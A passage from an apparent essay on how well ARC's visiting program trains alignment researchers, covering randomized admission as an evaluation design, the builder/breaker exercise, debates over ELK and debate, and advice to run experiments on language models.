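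Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. If that pattern holds for ARC, the alumni who benefit most may be those who move away from its research agenda, and their later success would be the hardest to trace back to ARC.

Chance can remove selection in a way that matching can't. A commenter on Matolcsi's post about quitting quoted an experiment in which people who couldn't make up their minds about an important decision, such as leaving a job, tossed a coin. Those whose coin told them to make the change were much more likely to do so, and were happier six months later, than those whose coin told them not to. A coin takes no account of talent or ambition, so neither can explain the difference. (Another commenter objected that nearly all of the effect came from people who left jobs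 or partners, and that it relied on their own reports of happiness.)

The experiment has nothing to do with research skill, but ARC could borrow its design by drawing lots among applicants it can't otherwise choose between. However, there would be few such applicants. Suppose ARC admitted 10 out of 20 this way, and 6 of those admitted later did excellent research, compared with 3 of the others. If the visit made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least that large in favor of those admitted about 18% of the time. A team that takes a handful of visitors at once would need years to get a clear answer.

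### Turning arguments into experiments

Some people doubt that skill on paper is what the field lacks. In an online debate about how to train alignment researchers, someone imagined Alice, who spends months on ELK, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob meanwhile works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge, and produces some modest, tangible results. The story was meant to favor Alice. (Her career resembles Matolcsi's.)

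A critic replied that Alice might be making a serious mistake, because the theoretical objections to ELK and debate do not prove that either method is impossible, and a method that fails in the worst case may still work on the networks people actually build. The critic compared this to the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists know of no fast algorithm that solves every case exactly, but they have fast algorithms for some restricted families of cases. If researchers had taken the worst-case objections to debate as final, they would not have run the experiment in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers.

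The critic thought more people should learn builder and breaker, and praised workshops at MATS that had taught a similar exercise. But they thought the skill most lacking in alignment was turning such arguments into experiments on leading language models.

A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* made a more specific version of this complaint, using another example involving a diamond. Suppose a network has already learned a lot from ordinary data, and researchers then reward it for approaching a diamond. It might come to pursue diamonds, or whatever the training process rewards. A breaker describes the second outcome, and the builder concludes that simple reward training is hopeless and starts designing something elaborate. The commenter would rather ask which conditions lead to each outcome. If the first few updates strengthen the network's concept of a diamond, a competing concept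 of the training process may never develop. Researchers could investigate this by finding the concepts that already influence a network's decisions and watching how further training changes them.

Demski replied that the builder is free to make that argument, and suspected that any bias toward counterexamples came from how people play the game, not from its rules. That is a fair defense of the rules, but people also learn habits from playing. At ARC a breaker wins by describing something that could happen, so someone with years of this practice may be slow to ask how often it would.

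Christiano would accept much of the criticism, since he wants theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel. One reason he gives in *My research methodology* is that the field should build capable applied teams before it needs them. Some questions also require measurement. A theorist might prove that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more to train than an unaligned one, but it matters a great deal whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and that has to be measured. Christiano had himself paused his theoretical work to help start applied work. By 2026 he thought the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

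If he is right about that balance, most alignment jobs open to a former visitor will involve experiments, and a stay at ARC may give little practice in running them. MATS lists basic experience with small networks as preferred but not essential for ARC's fellows. When Matolcsi left after 15 months, he still described himself as very bad at coding. Weak coding matters less now that AI can write the code, but a researcher still has to choose an experiment whose result would change somebody's mind.

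Matolcsi has since suggested that beginners could start with experiments like those of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who repeated some well-known tests on newer language models. One test showed that the newer models, unlike older ones, could benefit from meaningless filler text before an answer. Matolcsi thought such experiments were fairly obvious in hindsight and probably needed no special expertise, so an eager beginner should have run them long before. Someone with hiring experience replied that they wouldn't have counted a replication as strong evidence of research skill. Matolcsi guessed that a post like Greenblatt's would rank around the 90th percentile of MATS projects. A regular visitor to the program's symposiums put it nearer the 60th or 70th and thought a strong fellow could finish two to five such posts in one stay.
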